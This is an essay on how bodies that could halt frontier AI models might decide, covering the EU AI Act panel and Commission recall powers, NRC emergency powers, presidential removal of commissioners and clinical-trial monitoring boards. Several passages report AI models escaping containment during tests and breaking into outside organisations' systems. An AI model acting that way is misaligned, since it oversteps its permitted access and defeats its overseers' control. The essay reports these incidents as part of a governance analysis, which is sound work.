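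The panel can't demand documents from a developer, but the member leading a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to get them if at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. Only the rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, may read what the developer sends. So as many as 57 of the 60 members might vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence. The security experts who signed the open letter in June were in a similar position.

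The regulation does not require the panel to record minority views, so an alert need not state how many members opposed it or why. The panel could require this in its rules of procedure if the secretariat agreed. Members who disagree with their colleagues have one other option before a vote, which is to request a hearing with outsiders. If three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one, and the secretariat must publish the conclusions.

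### What the Commission must do, and what it may do

Like an auditor's referral under the FRONTIER Act, an alert requires a decision but not a halt. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information in that time, and the alert doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, and the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. Otherwise the AI Office closes the alert. The regulation doesn't require it to explain why, although it must give reasons for refusing a request for documents.

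Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider is obeying the law when documents don't settle the question. It must consult the AI Board first. A qualified alert is only one occasion for an investigation under the article, so the Commission can also investigate without one.

The testers could get unusually good access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces a second regulation, dated 20 July 2026 and in force since 10 August. Under this regulation, the Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logs that would show what the testers are doing. This would make a clean result more convincing, because a developer can't prepare its model for tests it can't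 see. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as testers without a further selection process.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a product normally means ending its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from people who already have it. The two would hardly differ for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but nobody could reliably recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The article calls these requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

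The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 doesn't set this condition for withdrawing or recalling a model. A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The Commission could recall a model even if the panel had voted against an alert, or leave it on sale even if the panel had voted unanimously for one. Its 27 commissioners decide by majority, though they can let one of them take routine decisions. National governments nominate these politicians and the European Parliament approves them, so the EU's decision-maker falls somewhere between a voting commission and elected politicians.

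The July 2026 regulation also lets the Commission act faster. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest thing in EU law to a provisional order against a frontier model, but the article doesn't specify when such a measure lapses. Because the measure requires a breach as well as a danger, a dangerous model would be harder to stop if its developer had followed every rule.

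### A narrow alert, from first request to recall

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has finished training its model and put it on sale in Europe. The scientific panel is as divided as the auditor and CAISI were, with 31 members putting the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and 29 putting it at 1%. The table shows how long a recall might take if the panel first asked for documents. The rules set time limits for only two of the steps, and the other times are guesses.

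| Step | Limit in the rules | Time assumed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 members authorise a request for documents | None | 1 week |
| AI Office approves the request | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Developer sends the documents | Set by the Commission | 3 weeks |
| Three members read them and the panel votes 31 to 29 | None | 2 weeks |
| AI Office decides to investigate | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| AI Office gets access and tests the model | None for the tests | 6 weeks |
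| Commission discusses remedies and requests a recall | None | 2 weeks |

The total is 18 weeks, during which people could go on using the model. The developer could also promise new safeguards during the discussions, and the Commission could make the promise legally binding instead of requesting a recall. If the developer refused a recall, the Commission would have to give it at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

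The process could be much quicker. If public test results alone persuaded 31 members, they could skip the request for documents and save six weeks. The AI Office could read the alert at once, and the Commission could use its urgent power within days. Most of the delay in the table comes from gathering evidence and from officials' own choices, so an already worried Commission could act almost as fast as Lutnick did.

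The 29 members who disagreed might have little influence on any of this. The AI Office would probably know the result of the vote, because it helps run the secretariat, but the provider might not. A provider facing a fine can ask to see the Commission's file, but this right doesn't cover the panel's internal documents. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for ignoring a recall without telling it that nearly half the panel had doubted the danger.

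If the alert had to state the vote and each side's reasons, the AI Office could use the six weeks of testing to examine the point the members disagreed about. As in the American example, both sides should accept a short suspension during useful tests, and the Commission could try to use its urgent power to impose one.

A recall would also apply only in the EU. People there would lose the model, while someone elsewhere could still use it to design a virus that spread to Europe. Suppose an EU recall did a quarter as much harm as a worldwide halt but averted only a tenth of the loss. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false worldwide halt, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 5%. If the danger stays where people use the model, the recall's harm and benefit would shrink by similar proportions, so the threshold would hardly change.

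### What has happened since enforcement began

The Commission once expected to rely more on the panel's alerts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that it would use them to monitor models from August 2025 until its full powers began a year later. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so for most of that year nobody could issue an alert. Anthropic released Fable 5 eight days after the appointments.

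The panel has 60 members, the maximum allowed. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* shows that most of them work at universities and that one is Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

Neither that page nor the Commission's report of the panel's November meeting mentions a qualified alert. The panel has been working less formally, including at a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that day about the AI Office's first requests for information to leading developers. The AI Office has therefore already used its powers without, as far as is known, any alert.

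The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the panel has since contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. Helping to write these questions may have been more useful than issuing an alert, because the AI Office was already investigating. An alert would matter more if officials were reluctant to investigate.

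Amendments to the AI Act have enlarged the AI Office's role. The European Commission says they put the office in charge of overseeing AI systems built on general-purpose models and AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The amendments don't appear to have changed the vote needed to issue an alert or the two-week limit. The urgent power to keep a model off the market is a more important change for an emergency halt, and the panel has no role in it.

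Critics mostly complain that enforcement is slow and understaffed. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission wanted to hire another 38 people for the office, but the hires depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, said regulators should focus on the few developers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. In November, three civil society groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the requests for information with stronger steps, up to taking models off the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that they also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself.

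The Commission's defenders can point out that it is using its powers in a sensible order. It asked the two companies for documents, judged the voluntary ones insufficient, and then made formal requests. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this statement new in connection with specific incidents. But by late November the Commission was still gathering information about a break-in that had happened in July, which is a reasonable pace for an investigation but much too slow for an emergency.

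The Commission's independence may be a bigger problem than the panel's. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, who feared that Washington would also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business. A trade war would do real harm, and elected leaders may legitimately weigh that. But the AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons, so the public might never learn whether it did so because of doubts about the science or fear of tariffs.

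Critics also disagree about which dangers should come first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission shouldn't spend all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control, and should consider fundamental rights too. The panel can't settle this dispute by producing better evidence about any one model.

### Models still in training

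The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Two incidents have led to a dispute about how far this exemption goes: the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test, and another in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews interviews with people on both sides. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service. An anonymous Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

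Scannell's reading fits the exemption better, since losing control of a model wouldn't usually count as putting it on the market, but the official's fits the purpose of the law, because an escaped model can harm Europeans as much as one they have paid for. No EU court has yet decided which reading is correct. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but even the anonymous official didn't claim that it has a general power over testing.

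Even if the Commission won this argument, it might not have the power to stop a training run. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern supplying that model to others. The urgent power could keep a model from going on sale, but the developer could continue to train it or use it internally. The Commission could threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, which might persuade a company to pause if it needed European customers. A company that planned to use its strongest model only within its American offices would have much less to lose.

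## The nuclear commission that handed its emergency powers to one member

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and can order them to shut down. Its five commissioners set policy by majority vote, but the chairman can act alone in an emergency at a plant. President Carter gave the chairman this power in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's record shows how a voting commission handles an emergency, although experts understand reactors much better than they understand AI models.

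### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the operators' mistakes turned a minor incident into a serious accident. The reactor had shut down, but its core was badly damaged, and Governor Richard Thornburgh urgently had to decide, on the advice of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whether to evacuate the people nearby. A needless evacuation, like a needless AI halt, could do real harm. About 25,000 people lived within five miles, and a 20-mile evacuation would have moved 650,000 people and emptied 13 hospitals and a prison.

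*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), reconstructs the next few days. On Thursday, NRC officials let the plant's owner discharge slightly radioactive waste water into the river because it was within legal limits and the tanks were nearly full. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, ordered a stop without knowing where the water had come from. Officials then spent hours agreeing on the wording of a press release before the discharge resumed after midnight.

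A worse mistake followed on Friday morning. An official at NRC headquarters had just calculated that leaking gas tanks could expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour when someone reported a reading of exactly 1,200 at the plant. The match was a coincidence. The reading came from a helicopter 130 feet above a vent, and the radiation hadn't come from those tanks. Senior staff didn't check this before advising the state to evacuate people up to ten miles downwind. The official who phoned the state apparently chose that distance himself. The state's own radiation expert went to the governor's office to argue against the evacuation. Shortly after 10 a.m., Hendrie told Thornburgh that no evacuation was needed, and he later apologised for the staff's error.

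When Thornburgh asked about pregnant women and small children, Hendrie said that if his own wife were pregnant, he would get her out "because we don't know what is going to happen". Thornburgh then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

The evacuation advice came from staff, not from a vote of the commissioners, who were in almost constant discussion. According to transcripts published by the NRC (1979), they went into "continuous" session that morning, so any conversation among a quorum counted as part of one long meeting. The NRC's transcript for Saturday (1979) lists all five in Hendrie's office from 10:27 a.m. But these discussions didn't give them better information. The Washington Post's *Russia covering nuclear accident* recalls Hendrie saying that he and the governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

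By Saturday, the commissioners faced a harder scientific question, which was whether the hydrogen inside the reactor would mix with enough oxygen to explode. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, consulted four independent sources with known credentials. They disagreed about how much oxygen the reactor was producing, but all said it was producing some. Mattson told the commissioners that afternoon that a flammable mixture was several days away, but by evening his consultants thought the mixture was almost flammable. Hendrie told reporters that people up to 20 miles away might have to leave if engineers tried to force the hydrogen out.

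Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, had concluded that no excess oxygen was forming. The company told the NRC on Thursday night and again late on Saturday, but Mattson said the message never reached him. The company was right, and Mattson later admitted that the NRC could have worked this out from the information it already had.

The commissioners' experts therefore agreed with one another and were wrong, while the people who disagreed worked for a company with an obvious interest in reassuring everyone. An AI developer's engineers could be in the same position during a halt. A decision-maker should at least get their calculations and have someone independent check them, rather than simply believe the engineers.

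The Kemeny Commission doubted that the "collegial mode" of five commissioners suited the management of an emergency, or of the agency. It found that the commissioners were unsure of their role and worked in Washington while most of their staff were in Maryland. These are serious criticisms, but the Kemeny Commission's own account only weakly supports blaming the number of commissioners. Most of the errors came from information that nobody had checked or passed on. A single administrator who heard the same false report from the same staff might have made the same mistake sooner. Hendrie, for example, acted quickly and alone to stop the waste water, without knowing what he was stopping.

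The case for putting one person in charge of communication is stronger. Thornburgh asked for a single expert he could rely on, and Carter sent Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor regulation. Denton had ordered the mistaken evacuation advice that morning, but at the plant he could see the evidence for himself. He also became the only official to brief reporters on the reactor's condition, which reduced contradictory statements.

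### What the 1980 plan gave the chairman

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator, whom the President could dismiss at any time. It also wanted to strengthen the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time outside experts. The committee would be able to raise any safety issue in a licensing hearing and require a formal answer from the agency. An auditor who refers a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act would have no such right.

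Carter chose to keep the commission and strengthen its chairman. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, supported this approach. According to a summary of GAO's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, it thought a commission was better for deciding policy but a stronger chairman would improve the agency's daily management.

Section 3 of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* transfers all the commission's functions to the chairman in "an emergency concerning a particular facility or materials" that the commission licenses or regulates. The chairman can declare the emergency, issue orders, decide specific policies, and advise the public and local authorities. The chairman can also delegate these powers to another commissioner or to staff.

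In return, the chairman must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other members informed "to the maximum extent possible under the emergency conditions", and give them a "complete and timely report" when the emergency is over. The plan doesn't require the chairman to consult them before acting, and it sets no date on which an order lapses unless they confirm it. They could therefore disagree with a shutdown for weeks without having a vote on it.

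Carter explained in the White House's *Message of the President* that the commission would have its say by approving plans for various contingencies in advance. He also wrote there that the public could hold "one individual" accountable for carrying out the commission's policies.

An AI commission could work similarly. Its members might vote in advance that a model's escape from a test environment justifies a provisional halt, and leave the chairman to decide whether a particular model has escaped. The chairman could then act within hours without having to decide under pressure how much risk is acceptable. But this works only for dangers the commission has foreseen. Before 1979, the nuclear industry and its regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island came from a combination of small failures they had hardly studied.

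### Jaczko and Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, assumed the emergency powers. German politicians shut down some of their country's reactors that month, but Jaczko didn't use his powers to stop American reactors. The dispute was about whether he had the powers and whether he had shut out his colleagues.

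The 1980 plan covers only places that the NRC licenses or regulates, and Fukushima is not one of them. An NRC rule reproduced by FindLaw likewise gives the chairman "ultimate authority" in an emergency involving an NRC licensee. Jaczko's supporters could answer that the NRC had to advise Americans in Japan and that similar American reactors might be at risk. Those are good reasons for the NRC to act quickly, but they don't make Fukushima a facility that it regulates.

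In October 2011, the other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House about Jaczko's leadership and also said that he had not kept them properly informed about Japan. *Jaczko Did Not Exceed Authority on Fukushima Accident Report Concludes* (Dalton, 2012) lists the allegations that the NRC's Inspector General investigated, including that Jaczko had exceeded his authority, failed to keep his colleagues fully informed and failed to report to them promptly afterwards.

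Congress divided over the complaint. *A Crisis of Leadership* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2011), written by the Republican majority's staff, set out the case against Jaczko. The office of Markey (2011), a Democratic congressman for whom Jaczko had once worked, defended him. It said he had kept the other commissioners fully informed and accused them of trying to delay the NRC's study of the lessons of Fukushima. If that was true, the commission's majority had used its votes to slow down a safety review.

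Two summaries of the Inspector General's June 2012 report seem to conflict but can both be right. According to the Associated Press (2012), the report upheld Jaczko's declaration of an emergency. Atomic Insights' *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*, a blog post critical of him, quotes a finding that his use of the powers was "not in keeping with the explicit language" of Section 3, and explains that he had relied on his general counsel's debatable reading of the law. The Inspector General evidently thought Jaczko had gone beyond the plain wording but had not acted improperly. World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes* similarly reported that the powers were meant for American plants but that the investigation found no impropriety.

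The findings on the other charges were mixed. The Associated Press reported that Jaczko had made "reasonable efforts" to keep his colleagues informed during the emergency. But the Inspector General also identified at least 15 occasions when senior staff or commissioners had found his behaviour intimidating or bullying. ExchangeMonitor's *Long-Awaited NRC IG Report Gets Mixed Reception on Capitol Hill* added that at other times he had tried to "control the flow of information to the commission". Jaczko, who had already announced his resignation, said in the *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko* that the report confirmed there had been no wrongdoing.

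The chairman's control over information may matter more than the emergency powers, because a chairman can influence colleagues' votes by deciding what they read, without taking those votes away. The 1980 plan offers one protection by letting any NRC employee go directly to any commissioner about a critical safety problem that the agency isn't dealing with properly. An AI commission would need at least that, and preferably a rule that every member receives test results directly from the testers.

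Congress added stricter reporting rules in December 2014. Under *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, the chairman must notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of invoking the emergency powers, and explain why. The chairman must then report to the committees at least weekly until giving up the powers. These rules make it harder to hide an emergency but still don't give the other commissioners a vote.

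The wording of an AI law could cause a similar dispute. If the law let a chairman act only on a danger from a particular licensed model, an accident at a foreign laboratory might not allow the chairman to act, even if American companies were using the same training method. A legislature that wanted to cover such cases would have to write them into the law.

### The shutdown order that staff withdrew at Davis-Besse

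In 2001 the NRC missed a serious danger at a plant in Ohio. Its staff made the decision, so the chairman did not use the emergency powers and the commissioners did not vote.

Engineers had found cracks at other plants in the nozzles that pass through the lid, or head, of a reactor vessel. The NRC wanted vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, but FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then accepted a shutdown on 16 February 2002. Workers repairing a nozzle afterwards found a deep cavity in the vessel head. Nuclear Engineering International reported that investigators traced it to corrosion by boric acid, which is present in the cooling water. The acid had eaten through the thick steel and left only a thin lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

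Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported the agency's defence that staff had considered only the risk from cracked nozzles and would have closed the plant immediately if they had known about the hole. That is probably true, but they didn't know about the hole because nobody had done the inspection they were agreeing to postpone.

The Inspector General's report came out on 30 December 2002. According to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*, it concluded that staff had let the owner delay the inspection by about six weeks, largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the company. The Inspector General also objected that the agency had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. He thought it should have been enough that nobody could give reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised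 the report.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that the NRC had no guidance written for deciding whether a plant should shut down. Staff had instead used guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, has an interest in making the decision look bad, but it quotes an NRC document directly. In that document, the NRC accepted that the risk of damage to the reactor's core could be "above the normally accepted guidelines" but still found no "undue risk" to the public.

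Cost is a legitimate consideration, but an unnecessary halt would have cost fairly little in this case, because the plant would soon have to stop anyway and the NRC was only choosing whether it stopped six weeks earlier. If a serious accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as losing those six weeks, an early shutdown is justified once the probability of an accident exceeds about 0.1%. Requiring near-certainty, such as a 99% probability, would make sense only if losing the six weeks were 99 times as bad as the accident.

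In 2007 the NRC learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for a dispute with its insurer. It concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than the company's earlier investigation had suggested. FirstEnergy had money at stake in the answer, so the new estimate calls for caution. If it was right, the six extra weeks would have been more dangerous than staff supposed. In that case, an inspection in December might have found only a small cavity or none, but it could also have revealed the leaking crack before the acid did most of the damage.

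Giving commissioners a vote doesn't help if the decision never reaches them. At Davis-Besse, staff negotiated with the company, withdrew their own draft order and settled the matter without a commission vote. An AI commission could face the same problem if its staff and a developer privately agreed on extra safeguards instead of a halt. One solution would be to require staff to send the commissioners any halt order they draft and then drop, along with any objections from colleagues who think it should go ahead. Any commissioner could then ask for a vote.

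### What a commission's vote is worth

An earlier incident at Davis-Besse suggests one advantage of having several commissioners. In September 1977 its operators turned off an emergency cooling system too soon, an error that the operators at Three Mile Island later repeated. According to the Kemeny Commission, an NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his superiors to take this seriously. He then went directly to two commissioners, who thought his concern deserved investigation, but he met them only a week before the Three Mile Island accident. If a single administrator had run the agency and dismissed his concern, he would have had nobody else at the top to go to.

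Commissioners can also bring different views to a decision. By law, no more than three of the NRC's five members can belong to the same party. Members who lose a vote can publish their reasons, which can show Congress and the courts where the majority's case is weak. A company trying to avoid a halt, or a rival trying to cause one, would have to win over three people. If Lutnick had needed two colleagues to agree to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, one of them might have asked to see whether weaker models could do the same thing.

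These advantages depend on the members judging for themselves. The five commissioners at Three Mile Island all relied on Mattson's estimate of the hydrogen risk, so their votes would have added little to it. A majority vote improves much less on one person's judgement when the members share the same sources and mistakes.

The usual objections to a commission are that it is slow and that nobody is clearly to blame for what it does. Voting can add little delay, because five people can meet within hours, as they did in 1979, but they need longer to understand the evidence. Blame is a problem mainly when a commission does nothing, because if a danger never comes to a vote, there is no record of who ignored it. If each commissioner had to vote on every referral and give reasons, the public would know whom to hold responsible.

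A commission could also let its chairman issue a provisional order alone and require the members to confirm it within a week. The 1980 plan lets the chairman act alone but doesn't require the members to confirm the order. With both rules, a dangerous system would stop immediately, and a mistaken or vindictive order would end within days unless a majority supported it. The members should vote on the latest evidence and not confirm the order merely because the chairman has already committed the agency.

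### Whether a president can dismiss commissioners who disagree

A commission offers much less protection against political pressure if the President can dismiss its members. For 90 years, Congress could prevent this at many agencies by allowing dismissal only for a cause such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because keeping them was "inconsistent" with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he could, ending the protection for that commission and overruling the 1935 precedent that had upheld it.

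In his opinion, Chief Justice Roberts borrows an argument from Alexander Hamilton that resembles the Kemeny Commission's. Hamilton wrote that having several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". On this view, voters can't hold a President responsible for officials the President can't dismiss. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't specifically address removal and that the decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

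The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions like the NRC at will. The case did not concern the NRC, but *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics warned the ruling could be used against it. Trump had already dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause.

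A new AI commission would almost certainly fall under the ruling if it could order halts. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties", and a commission that ordered an AI developer to halt would be doing that. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's board members keep their protection because of its "distinct historical tradition", which an AI commission would not have.

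Suppose three of five AI commissioners oppose a halt that the President wants. If three members make a quorum, as at the NRC, the President could dismiss two opponents and get the halt by two votes to one. If three members supported a halt that the President opposed, dismissing all three would leave too few to hold a vote. These dismissals would be public and might hurt the President politically, whereas the President can pressure a single official in a private telephone call. But a commissioner who expects to be dismissed may also give in before anyone outside the commission notices.

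The NRC's emergency powers had less protection from the President even before the ruling, because the President chooses which commissioner is chairman and can choose another at any time. Congress could avoid this in an AI law by letting the commissioners elect their chairman, although the President could still dismiss whomever they elected.

Congress can still set the voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests minimum quorums, or supermajorities that require agreement from at least one commissioner from the minority party, but warns that such rules may slow an agency or leave it unable to act. Requiring four votes out of five for a provisional halt would be risky, because two sceptical members could keep a dangerous system running. A supermajority would be safer for renewing a halt after several weeks, when commissioners should have better evidence and the developer has already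 borne much of the cost. Even this rule would not stop a President from dismissing the minority's members and, with the Senate's consent, appointing more agreeable ones.

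## Expert panels that can stop a trial or an AI release

Officials at Three Mile Island had to work out during the accident how much evidence would justify an evacuation. Medical researchers try to settle such questions before a trial begins. Many clinical trials have a monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who check the results as they come in and can call for the trial to stop. OpenAI has a committee with a similar job, which can hold back a new model. Monitoring boards have much better measures of harm than any AI panel, but their members can still disagree. In 2004 one board divided over a trial of oestrogen tablets, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had to decide.

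### How a monitoring board works

In many trials, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The monitoring board, usually made up of doctors and statisticians, sees the unblinded results comparing the two groups and keeps them confidential. Trials normally bar the study's investigators and the manufacturer's employees from the board and from any session where members discuss results by treatment group (Ellenberg 2012, *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*).

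Deciding whom else to exclude is harder, because the scientists who know most about a drug often have some link to its maker. Ellenberg gives the example of Vioxx, which was withdrawn because of its effects on the heart and blood vessels. The chairman of one important trial's board turned out to have had significant financial ties to the manufacturer. Nobody can prove whether such ties affected a person's judgement.

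Many trials also use two statisticians. One helps run the study, and the other analyses the interim results for the board, so the people who might change the study's design don't know which way the results are going.

A monitoring board usually only advises, like the EU's scientific panel, and the trial's sponsor decides. But a sponsor that rejected a recommendation to stop would have to keep giving people a drug that its own experts thought harmful, and few sponsors would want to explain that later.

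### Why an early look needs stronger evidence

A board that checks the results repeatedly has more chances to be misled by luck. Suppose a drug has no effect on strokes, and two equal groups of participants will have 100 strokes between them by the end of the trial. Each stroke is equally likely to happen in either group. If the board looks only at the end, and blames the drug if at least 60 of the strokes are in the drug group, it will be wrong 2.8% of the time.

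Now suppose that the board also checks the results after 50 strokes, using a similar standard, such as at least 32 of the 50, which luck alone would produce 3.2% of the time. The board then has two chances to raise a false alarm, so the total risk of one rises to 5.0%. If the board requires at least 35 of the 50 instead, the total risk is only 3.0%.

| When the board looks | Strokes in the drug group that count as proof of harm | Chance of blaming a harmless drug |
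|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 60 of 100 | 2.8% |
| Halfway and at the end, with similar standards | 32 of 50, or 60 of 100 | 5.0% |
| Halfway and at the end, with a stricter early standard | 35 of 50, or 60 of 100 | 3.0% |

Under the stricter rule, the drug group must have 20 more strokes than the placebo group at either look, which means 70% of all strokes halfway through but only 60% at the end. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a widely used stopping rule, works this way. It requires very strong evidence at first and relaxes almost to the usual standard by the final look. But if the drug does cause strokes, it will harm more people before the board stops the trial.

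### What the Women's Health Initiative agreed in advance

The Women's Health Initiative was a large American research programme that tested, among other things, whether hormone tablets prevent heart disease in women past the menopause. One trial gave oestrogen and the hormone progestin to women who still had a uterus, and the other gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which is part of the NIH, sponsored both trials, and its director appointed the monitoring board.

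*Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the board prepared to decide whether to stop a trial. Statisticians made up results that the trials might show with about two-thirds of the data in, some better than expected and some worse. For each set of results, board members said whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. Their answers showed which outcomes mattered most to them and let each member see how the others were thinking. The statisticians then wrote stopping rules to match the answers.

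The rules provided for 15 half-yearly interim analyses with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. The board would consider stopping the trial for harm if any one of several outcomes, including heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and hip fracture, crossed its boundary. It would also check a "global index", which recorded the first of these events each woman suffered, to see whether the tablets seemed harmful overall.

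The plan treated a missed danger as worse than a false halt, because the volunteers were healthy and the trial had a duty to protect them. It therefore allowed a 10% risk of a false alarm about harm but only a 5% risk of a false claim of benefit. However, for harms other than breast cancer, it divided the 10% among the outcomes, which made the boundary for each one stricter.

The plan's designers expected the hormones to take years to have their full effect, so they gave little weight to early differences between the groups. Strokes and heart attacks in the first few years therefore hardly counted, yet the harm seemed to appear early. The board then asked for the unweighted figures as well. In 2000 and again in 2001, it recommended telling participants about the risk, although no individual disease had crossed its boundary.

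In the spring of 2002, the breast cancer result in the combined trial was 3.19 standard errors from no effect, past the stopping boundary of 2.32. The board unanimously recommended stopping, and the institute ended that trial in July, about three years early.

### The oestrogen-alone trial

The results of the second trial, which had 10,739 participants, were less clear. According to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, women taking oestrogen had strokes at 1.35 times the rate of women taking the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.70). If the board had checked only one disease once, this would have been statistically significant, because the interval excludes 1, which means no difference. But the board had been checking several diseases every six months, so its boundary was stricter, and neither stroke nor any other disease had crossed it.

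Some board members wanted the women to stop taking the tablets, while others preferred to continue the trial and warn the participants again. They had all seen the same figures, so they probably disagreed mainly about how much risk a healthy volunteer should bear to obtain the remaining evidence, a question that a stopping boundary can't settle.

The NIH made the decision itself and ended the trial in February 2004, about a year early. Anderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the heart institute, explain that the tablets increased the risk of stroke and that continuing was unlikely to show either the hoped-for protection against heart disease or an increase in breast cancer. If another year probably wouldn't answer the trial's main questions, stopping would lose little. The probability of harm needed to justify stopping was therefore low, and a result that fell short of the statistical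 boundary could be enough.

One objection is that a boundary means little if the sponsor can stop a trial when no result has crossed it. Ellenberg argues that everyone should accept the criteria beforehand and depart from them only when unexpected findings complicate the balance of benefit and risk. Anderson and colleagues answer this kind of concern by noting that trials typically depart from their design assumptions, which makes the board's judgement more important. The oestrogen decision arguably meets both standards, since the expected benefit to the heart had not appeared.

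The board's independence is a more serious concern. Ellenberg draws on an account by board members, *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007). The institute's staff saw the interim data, participated fully in the meetings, refused to let the board discuss its recommendations without them, and at times pressed it to favor a particular decision. Ellenberg thinks such pressure undermines the idea of an independent committee, especially when the experts depend on the NIH for research money.

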